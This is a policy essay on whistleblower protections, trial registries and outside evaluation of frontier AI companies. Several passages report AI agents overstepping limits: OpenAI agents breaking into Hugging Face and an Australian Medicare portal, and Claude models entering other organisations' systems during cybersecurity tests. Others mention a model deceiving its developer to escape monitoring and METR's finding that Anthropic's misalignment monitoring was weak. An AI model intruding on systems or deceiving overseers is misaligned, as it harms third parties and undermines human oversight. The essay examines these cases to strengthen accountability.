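California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American state law specifically to protect frontier AI staff. According to LawAI, it protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53 itself, but only "covered employees" who report a catastrophic risk where the company has broken no law. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Under the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107*, these incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

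Tomek Korbak, who worked on monitoring at OpenAI, probably met that description. Jacob Coxon, who researched how to train models at Anthropic, may not have, though someone who trains a model could easily notice a hazard in it. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) blames late amendments for narrowing who qualifies.

The threshold for a catastrophic risk is also high. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026) describes it as a significant and foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An employee who expected a model to cause 40 deaths would have to find a violation of law to report instead.

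SB 53 imposes useful duties that apply before anyone suffers retaliation. Large developers, defined in CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026) as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must run an anonymous internal channel. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) adds that these developers must give the person who reported a monthly update and send officers and directors quarterly summaries. OpenAI's published policy, by contrast, sets no deadline for updates on AI safety concerns. Under SB 53, staff must also receive and acknowledge a written notice of their rights every year.

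The remedies are weaker. An employee who sues successfully under the California Legislature's *SB 53* can recover attorney's fees, but the law does not explicitly allow compensation for lost income or distress, as two lawyers who represent whistleblowers point out in Bloomberg Government. The law bans contracts that stop staff from disclosing information, but only to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with power to act. The lawyers overstate the ban when they say it covers contracts that stop staff from speaking publicly. It does not cover disclosures to METR, the outside evaluator that Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him for talking to.

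### The proposed federal law

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would fill several of these gaps. It would protect reports about a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI, with no minimum number of deaths. It would also protect reports of security holes that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, the subject of Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board. Employees could not sign these rights away. The bill uses AIR21's burden of proof but would let a complainant seek a jury trial in federal court if the Labor Department has not decided within 180 days.

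| Law | Who it covers | Subjects | Recipients | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR21 | Staff of airlines, aircraft makers and their contractors | Suspected breaches of aviation safety rules | The employer or the federal government | Reinstatement, back pay, damages |
| EU directive | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act | The employer or authorities, and the public under certain conditions | Compensation and penalties under national law |
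| SB 53 | Staff of frontier developers, with wider rights for risk staff | Violations of SB 53, catastrophic risks | The attorney general, federal authorities, certain people in the company | Court orders, attorney's fees |
| Federal AI bill (not law) | Current and former employees and contractors | Federal violations, poorly handled dangers, security holes | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, certain people in the company | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

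Gitau and colleagues support the bill but strongly recommend removing the words "failure to appropriately respond", which they think weaken the protection. With those words, an employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and the company could cite almost any response in its defence. They would make reporting the danger enough for protection, as the law for federal employees does. Companies might object that staff would then report hazards that managers were already fixing. But a regulator can easily close such a report, while a court might take years to decide what response is appropriate.

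Double back pay may also be less generous than it sounds. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If a court counted only the cash, double back pay for one year would be $480,000 to $620,000, roughly one year's total pay. The engineer could still lose unvested equity worth several times as much. Courts disagree about whether such equity counts as back pay, and Gitau and colleagues want the bill to include it explicitly.

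They also found that the bill would miss some well-placed witnesses. An employee of an outside evaluator such as METR has no employment contract with the AI company, and so might have no claim if that company retaliated. Foreign staff who lose their jobs can also lose the right to live in the United States. Experience with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at listed companies, suggests that such gaps matter. Gitau and colleagues report that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases under that law, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary.

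The bill has support from both parties but has made little progress. BillTrack50 listed seven Senate sponsors in May 2026, and its last recorded action was still the referral to committee a year earlier. That June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, called the amendment the bill's best chance of reaching a vote. In August they were still urging Congress to improve the wording.

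Other AI legislation has since attracted more attention. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups sent Senate leaders a letter that mentioned whistleblower protection only as one of several further measures deserving attention. The three main federal proposals on frontier AI would leave stronger state laws in place, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), so California's protections would survive if one of them passed.

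### Paying for information

Under the US False Claims Act, anyone who knows that a company has defrauded the federal government can sue on the government's behalf. The person files the complaint under seal so the Justice Department can investigate before the company or the public learns of it. A company found liable pays three times the government's loss, plus penalties, and the person who sued normally gets 15% to 30% of what the government recovers.

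David Franklin, a microbiologist, used the law against the drug company Parke-Davis. He joined the company in 1996 as a medical liaison, a scientist who talks to doctors about its drugs, and left after about four months. US regulators had approved the drug Neurontin only as an additional treatment for epilepsy. Franklin alleged that the company promoted it for pain, bipolar disorder and other conditions without good evidence that it worked. Doctors may prescribe a drug for unapproved uses, but the company could not lawfully promote those uses. Franklin argued that the promotion had caused Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to pay for prescriptions it should not have covered.

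Franklin sued in August 1996. Pfizer later bought Parke-Davis's parent company, Warner-Lambert, which pleaded guilty to criminal charges in May 2004 and agreed to pay $430 million. Franklin received about $24.6 million. The lawsuit also made internal marketing documents public, and researchers later used them to study how the company had promoted the drug.

Franklin's case shows that a large reward can make a long and risky lawsuit worth bringing, but the lawsuit was a slow way to warn patients. Nearly eight years passed between the complaint and the settlement, and Neurontin's annual sales grew to about $2.7 billion in 2003. The whole settlement equaled only about 16% of that year's sales.

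The SEC pays for tips without requiring a lawsuit. If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the person who supplied it gets 10% to 30% of them. Bullock and Arnold report that the agency had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people by mid-2025. That averages about $5 million each, but one award of $279 million in 2023 made up an eighth of the total, so most people got much less.

Both programmes fund rewards from money that the wrongdoer pays. A company that creates a serious but lawful hazard owes no penalty, so there is no money for a reward. An AI engineer might qualify if the company had lied to investors about safety, or had used false test results to sell a model to a government agency.

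### An engineer who tells a journalist

Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical engineer illustrates how these limits combine. The engineer's safety test shows that a new model can carry out devastating cyberattacks. Suppose the company releases the model in California with weak safeguards but breaks no law, because it makes no false statements about the test. The engineer tells a newspaper, and the company fires them for breach of confidentiality.

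| Law | Protection for telling a government agency | Protection for telling a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | None, without a possible securities violation | None |
| Silenced No More Act | None, because the conduct is lawful | None, for the same reason |
| California's general whistleblower law | None, because the conduct is lawful | None |
| SB 53 | Only for a covered employee and a catastrophic risk | None |
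| Federal AI bill, if passed | Probably, if the company's response was inadequate | None |
| British law, for an engineer in London | Probably, if the agency is an approved recipient | Possibly |
| EU directive, for an engineer in Paris | Yes, if the engineer reasonably suspects a breach of the AI Act | Possibly |

SB 53 would probably not help even if the engineer had gone to the attorney general. In Bullock and Arnold's example, the attacks would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage, far below the law's $1 billion threshold, so the engineer would have to show a risk to more than 50 lives. New York offers broader protection. Unlike most states, as Sayidali and colleagues note, it protects reports of dangers that break no law, but those reports must go to a supervisor or a public body.

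American trade secret law contains a similar gap. Since 2016 a federal statute has protected people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report a suspected violation of law. An engineer who gave an agency technical details of a hazard that broke no law could not rely on the statute.

American law would protect the engineer more for exposing a lie about the test than for exposing the danger. If the company had lied, the engineer could report a deception of investors to the SEC, or sue under the False Claims Act if the government had bought the model. In California, they could perhaps also tell a journalist about the unlawful conduct.

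In London the engineer could go to the press if they reasonably believed the information was substantially true, did not act for personal gain, and had already told the employer or reasonably feared retaliation for doing so. A tribunal would also consider whether going to the press was reasonable in the circumstances. In Paris the engineer would normally have to tell an authority first and wait, usually for three months, unless the danger was imminent or the authority was unlikely to act. In both cities the engineer would have some doubt about being protected, because a judge decides afterwards whether they met the conditions.

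Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to protect public disclosure on similar terms. Federal employees already have such a right, although Gitau and colleagues describe the proposal as unprecedented in the United States. In 2003 Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter that the government had cancelled marshals' overnight missions despite a warning about hijackings. The government reversed the decision after members of Congress objected, and later dismissed MacLean. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that no statute had prohibited the disclosure, so the law protecting federal whistleblowers could cover it. Congress would therefore be extending an existing idea to private companies, where commercial secrets are an added problem.

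Without such a law, the California engineer's best protection is anonymity. The state lets journalists refuse to name their sources, but this won't help much if only five people saw the test result.

### Whether the laws change what people do

The Glassdoor study by Sockin, Sojourner and Starr is some of the best evidence on the effects of voiding silence clauses, because it compared the three states that narrowed NDAs with other states. The 24% rise in mentions of harassment is relative, so if 2% of reviews had mentioned it before (an invented figure), about 2.5% would have afterwards. Glassdoor reviews are anonymous, so the old clauses had evidently discouraged even people whom employers would have struggled to identify.

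Evidence on retaliation rules is less encouraging. The Sarbanes-Oxley protections had no visible effect in the fraud study by Dyck and colleagues. Richard Moberly, a law professor, studied the first three years of decisions under the Act and found that employees won only 3.6% of the cases that Labor Department investigators decided and 6.5% of those that went before its judges. Some claims were surely weak, and employers may have settled the strongest ones before a decision. But a lawyer consulted in those years would still have told an employee that the odds of winning were poor.

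The evidence for rewards is stronger. Accounting researchers Philip Berger and Heemin Lee studied what happened after the SEC began paying for tips. Some companies were already covered by state laws offering similar rewards because state pension funds owned their shares, so the new programme changed less for them. Compared with those companies, the others became 12% to 22% less likely to commit accounting fraud. The comparison is indirect and covers only financial misconduct, but it measures prevention as well as detection.

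The economist Jetson Leder-Luis studied four types of Medicare fraud that False Claims Act lawsuits had exposed. Medicare is the public insurance programme for older Americans. He compared spending on the treatments involved with an estimate of what it would have been without the lawsuits. The suits recovered about $1.9 billion, and he estimated that they saved roughly $19 billion over the following five years by discouraging similar billing. He chose successful cases, so the average lawsuit probably saves much less.

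None of these studies measured reports about dangerous technology. Accounting fraud leaves records that an investigator can check against accounting rules, while people may disagree in good faith about whether a model is too dangerous to release. The results suggest that money and clear rights affect disclosure, but they can't show how many more AI hazards would become public under the federal bill.

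### False reports, secrets and trust inside the company

Companies worry that these laws will encourage false or trivial reports, and the SEC's experience shows that the problem is real. The agency received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 fiscal year, more than 14,000 of them from two people. Sorting through such reports takes time that investigators could spend on better ones.

Larger rewards for whistleblowers do not seem to make the average case worse. Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos compared False Claims Act suits in American courts that were more favourable to whistleblowers with suits in courts that were less favourable. Where the financial incentives were stronger, people filed more lawsuits, the Justice Department investigated them for longer, and they were more likely to end in a settlement. People who sue need a lawyer and risk their careers, which probably discourages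 weak claims, but a system of free online tips has no such deterrent.

The rules also include safeguards against false reports. The federal AI bill would require employees to reasonably believe what they report, and the EU directive requires member states to penalise people who knowingly report false information. A stricter standard, such as requiring the employee to be right, would stop more mistaken reports, but it would also deter an engineer who has one alarming result and no authority to repeat the test.

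Whether a report leaks secrets depends mostly on who receives it. Bullock and Arnold defend the federal bill's exclusion of the media partly because it keeps technical details away from competitors. None of these laws would protect an engineer who sold model weights to a rival. Little systematic evidence exists on how often agencies lose control of what whistleblowers give them. An agency that receives details of a model's weaknesses would become a target for hackers, which is a reason to give it secure systems and to let employees describe a hazard before they hand over the technical details.

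Some employers also fear that staff will skip internal channels to collect a reward. British financial regulators raised this concern in 2014 when they advised against paying for tips. However, about three-quarters of the current and former insiders whom the SEC rewarded in 2021 had raised their concern internally first, although the agency would have paid them even if they had not. The British regulators also said they had seen no evidence that rewards improved the number or quality of reports, an argument that the later American studies weaken.

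The details of a reward scheme can strengthen the habit of reporting internally first. If an employee reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC uses the earlier date when deciding awards, so a colleague who contacts it during the company's investigation doesn't gain priority. But American law sometimes discourages internal reporting. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the retaliation protections attached to the SEC's reward programme cover only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who tells only a manager therefore has less protection than one who goes straight to the SEC.

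## Duties to publish that do not depend on a whistleblower

Whistleblower protections and rewards only work if an employee decides to speak. A law can avoid relying on that decision by requiring a company to register a test publicly before anyone knows the result, so that outsiders notice if the result never appears. It can also give an outsider access to the company's evidence. Drug companies have had to register trials for about two decades, long enough for researchers to measure the effect. Most of the equivalent duties for AI companies are less than two years old.

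### How a trial registry exposes a missing result

The US government opened ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry of medical trials, in 2000, but many companies left their trials out. In September 2004 the editors of a group of leading medical journals, including *JAMA* and *The Lancet*, announced that they would publish a trial only if its sponsor had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The rule covered trials that began enrolling from July 2005, and sponsors had a few extra weeks to register older ones. The editors had no legal power over drug companies, but the companies wanted to publish in their journals. Between May and October 2005, the registry grew from 13,153 trials to 22,714.

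A 2007 US law went further by requiring sponsors of most clinical trials beyond the earliest phase to post results on the registry within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome, even if no journal publishes them. Sponsors can get more time if the product is awaiting approval. The maximum fine, originally $10,000 for each day of delay, has since risen with inflation.

Suppose a company registers a trial whose main outcome is heart attacks within a year, and finishes collecting data in June 2025. In July 2026 anyone can look up the registry entry and see that the results are overdue, even if everybody who worked on the trial has signed a confidentiality agreement. If the company publishes a paper about blood pressure instead, a reader can compare it with the entry and see that the heart attack results are missing.

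Somebody has to compare the published papers with the registry. Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues did this in 2009 for 147 properly registered trials and found that the outcomes in 46 of the papers (31%) did not match those registered. They could tell what difference this made in 23 cases, and in 19 of those the change favoured a statistically significant result. The journals had enforced registration without checking the papers against the registry.

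A registry also covers only the kinds of study the rules define. It would have missed Philip Morris's experiments on rats and Merck's pooled analysis of deaths among people taking Vioxx, because neither was a new trial in patients.

### Trial results before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart and circulatory disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, two (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

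Registration could have this effect because a large trial measures many outcomes, and without a public record of the main one, researchers can wait for the results and then emphasise whichever outcome improved. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If researchers had been free to present that benefit as the main result, about half of the later trials would have looked successful, close to the earlier rate.

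But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Ordinary treatment for heart disease was improving, which left a new drug less room to help. Kaplan and Irvin note that approvals of new cardiovascular drugs had been falling since about 1998, so researchers may have had fewer good drugs to test. They ruled out the possibility that later trials compared drugs with effective alternatives instead of placebos, because the share using placebos barely changed (60% before and 64% after).

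Their list of trials raises two further doubts. Eighteen of the 25 later trials were funded before 2000, so registration can't have influenced their original design, though it could still have stopped researchers from switching outcomes later. Eight of the later trials tested hormones, vitamins or omega-3 fats, which may have been weaker treatments, but this doesn't explain much of the drop, because the success rate without those eight is still only two in 17, or 12%.

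Results from other very large trials suggest the earlier success rate was unusually high. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 of 120 such trials (28%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Registration probably explains part of the fall that Kaplan and Irvin found, but their study can't show how much.

In their follow-up study of newer antidepressants, Turner and colleagues could check journal reports against an independent standard, because the FDA had judged each trial from the company's full data. Of the 15 trials that the FDA did not consider positive, journals reported seven accurately and two as positive, and the other six were never published. Published papers still made the newer drugs look more effective than the FDA's data did, but the gap in effect size was 0.05, half what it had been for the older drugs.

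Fifteen trials are too few for a precise estimate, since seven out of 15 is compatible with a true rate of accurate reporting from about 21% to 73%. Companies had also faced lawsuits and bad publicity over hidden trials in the meantime, so they might have published more of their failures even without a registry.

### Results that sponsors never posted

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due under the 2007 law. Sponsors had posted results for 1,722 of them (41%) on time, and compliance was not improving. Including late reports, 2,686 trials (64%) had results on the registry and 1,523 had none.

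Universities, hospitals and governments broke the rules far more often than companies did, and trials sponsored by the US government were the least likely to meet the deadline, according to CIToday (2020). Those sponsors usually have less money at stake in a result than a drug company does, so much of the missing information is probably due to neglect rather than concealment. Companies also employ people to handle regulatory paperwork and need the FDA's goodwill to sell their products.

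DeVito and colleagues blamed weak enforcement. When they published their study, the government had never fined anyone under the law, although it could have fined the sponsor of a single trial a year late $3.65 million, before adjusting for inflation. The FDA did not send its first formal notice of noncompliance until April 2021, more than 13 years after the law passed. An editor who enforces the journals' rule only has to reject a paper, while the FDA has to start a legal process against a university or a company.

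Journals may have published some of those 1,523 trials, but the law was meant to let doctors find the results without relying on journals. Missing data make treatment guidelines less reliable, according to InSight+, an Australian medical publication. DeVito and colleagues could count the missing results and name the sponsors without an insider's help, which nobody could have done for trials in general before registration.

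### Incident reports and safety frameworks for AI

California, New York and the European Union require some AI developers to publish a safety framework, which explains how they will assess and manage severe risks, and to report serious incidents to the government. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers that use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model, but most duties apply only to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers of such models can comply with the Act.

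| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Documents for the public | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to manage the risk |
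| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

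The American penalties are small for these companies. For a developer that has just reached the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the largest developers it is a far smaller share. A fine might still hurt a company's reputation, but experience with drug trials suggests that the willingness to impose fines matters more than their maximum size.

The definition of an incident is a bigger weakness. SB 53 counts an event as an incident only if someone is killed or injured or a catastrophic risk causes harm, apart from certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian Medicare portal without injuring anyone, so the company could plausibly argue that it had no duty to tell California about either break-in. The EU code is broader and allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model,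 but a company might dispute whether the rule covers a model it was still testing.

A reporting deadline also starts only when the company learns of a problem. New York's 72-hour rule would not have helped OpenAI discover the Medicare breach sooner. It could have shortened the 29 days OpenAI then took to notify the Australian agency, if the law had covered the breach and the state had passed the warning on.

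California exempts incident reports from its public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year, starting in January 2027, so outsiders can't yet see how many reports it has received. Secrecy is useful because a report may describe a security hole that is still open. But it can also mean that a regulator knows about a problem for years while the people affected do not, as happened with the FDA and the unpublished antidepressant trials.

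Outsiders have already used the published frameworks to challenge a company without a source inside it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying the framework's wording was ambiguous and the safeguards did not apply to that model. The Midas Project had compared OpenAI's framework with what the company had said about the model, much as Mathieu and colleagues compared papers with the trial registry.

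Developers write their own frameworks, and SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer that breaks its framework, which gives developers a reason to promise less. Anthropic has a "frontier compliance framework" alongside its older and more demanding Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy at Encode, criticised the new document as weaker and said it had no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses models internally. Dario Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Flexibility has some value when models change every few months, but outsiders lose a way to hold the company to its commitments.

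### What METR found at Anthropic

An outside evaluator can examine evidence that no company would publish. Anthropic said in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. It explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, was commercially sensitive.

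While preparing for an evaluator, Anthropic had already found an incident that its own search missed. In July the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and announced three cases in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff noticed a set that the search had left out and found a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The fourth case came out without an employee having to accuse anyone, but the public learned of it about eight months after it happened.

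METR has also caught mistakes in Anthropic's reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research in a way that led to catastrophe. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, but thought the report itself did not support it.

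METR's October review examined a harder question, whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. Anthropic had claimed that this risk was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

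The three reviewers had read Anthropic's internal report, which contained examples missing from the public one. Those examples led them to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) would therefore have got too favourable an impression of one of the main safeguards. METR's review corrected that impression, but readers have to trust METR's judgement because they can't see the examples and assess them for themselves.

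The same thing happened with a number that November. In its public report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more.

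Anthropic's public sentence was accurate, but its wording encouraged readers to think that the company was safely below an early warning threshold it might already have reached. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, though it found it plausible that they had crossed that threshold.

### Who controls the evaluator's right to publish

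Anthropic and METR have agreed different terms for different pieces of work.

| METR's work in 2026 | Anthropic's power over the text | What Anthropic did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Test of Claude Mythos 5.1 before release (September) | Could review and edit METR's summary | METR approved the final text |
| Review of the misalignment section (20 October) | Could veto publication or redact any part | Redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after its comments |
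| Assessment of how far AI speeds up research (5 November) | Could redact non-public information | Redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

The details of the September test come from METR (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings under the newer terms. It can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

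Anthropic thus redacted the most when it had given up its veto, probably because METR had seen much more by then. The October review drew only on a report that Anthropic had written for others to read, while the November assessment used extensive internal data. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of openness, because a company can avoid redacting anything by showing the evaluator very little.

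Anthropic described the November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is reasonable, because the best evidence that AI speeds up research may also show competitors how to do the same. But the company also gains commercially from the secrecy, and outsiders can't check whether each deletion served the stated purpose.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR had secured the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR could also publish its main conclusions about risk and a table describing the evidence it had to leave out. If METR had been unable to disclose redactions, readers might have taken the remaining evidence for the whole case. METR's *Frontier Risk Report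 (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, told readers that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what it noted.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that none of this is real oversight, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to AI company staff, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar connections would have to withdraw from an audit.

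The October review is evidence against the suspicion that METR goes easy on Anthropic. It severely criticised Anthropic's case when Anthropic could have blocked publication. But it can't show what would happen if METR reached a conclusion that threatened a major release, and METR knows that its future access depends on Anthropic's consent.

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors get their powers from the law, so a bank can't make them leave. The comparison is less helpful on publication, because American supervisors must keep most of their findings about a bank confidential. An AI law could give evaluators a similar right of entry and let a regulator or another neutral body settle disputes over redactions. SB 53 sets a few rules for redactions in a company's own documents. A developer that redacts its published framework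 must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The law does not require developers to admit outside evaluators.

### Where the comparison with drug trials breaks down

Clinical trial registration works because a sponsor can say in advance who will take the drug, what researchers will measure and when. Companies could register some AI tests in the same way. For example, a company might register a plan to give a model 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks, and to count the test as failed if the model complies with more than ten. It would also need to specify the model version, the number of attempts at each request and the safeguards in place, since changing any of these could change the result.

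The company would also have to report every run. If a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing such a test by luck, a company that tries ten slightly different set-ups has a 65% chance of getting at least one pass, assuming the results are independent. It could then publish only that pass. A registry that listed all ten runs would show what the company had left out.

Much safety research has no outcome that a company could register in advance. OpenAI, for example, did not set out to measure whether its agents would break into Hugging Face. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. A good score on an existing test may mean only that training taught the model to do well on that test, and companies' claims about safety are often too vague to verify.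 A company that registered a bad measure in advance would have to report the result, but the measure would still be bad.

Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, wants outside investigators to behave more like scientists than auditors. They would look for new evidence and publish as much of it as they could, along with their methods, so that other experts could reach their own conclusions and judge the quality of the investigation. METR's November assessment shows how difficult that is when the company decides what is confidential.

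A registry could require less for open-ended research. A company might list the subject of each major safety study, its start date and a date by which it will publish the results or explain why not. An entry for Project Mercury, Meta's study of people who stopped using Facebook, would have shown in 2020 that the company had begun the work and then abandoned it. Meta could have given its scientific reasons then, instead of after a lawsuit produced the documents five years later. Competitors would learn something from a public list, though the subject of a safety study usually reveals much less than its methods.

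Any duty to publish results also gives a company a reason not to run the test. The FDA counters this by refusing to approve a drug without trial evidence. American law doesn't require an AI model to pass any particular safety test before release, and SB 53 mainly requires a company to describe the assessments it chose to do. The EU code goes further and commits its signatories to evaluate their most capable models for severe risks, in most cases with independent outside evaluators. Meta has declined to sign, but the AI Act still requires it to evaluate any model posing systemic risk that it offers in Europe.
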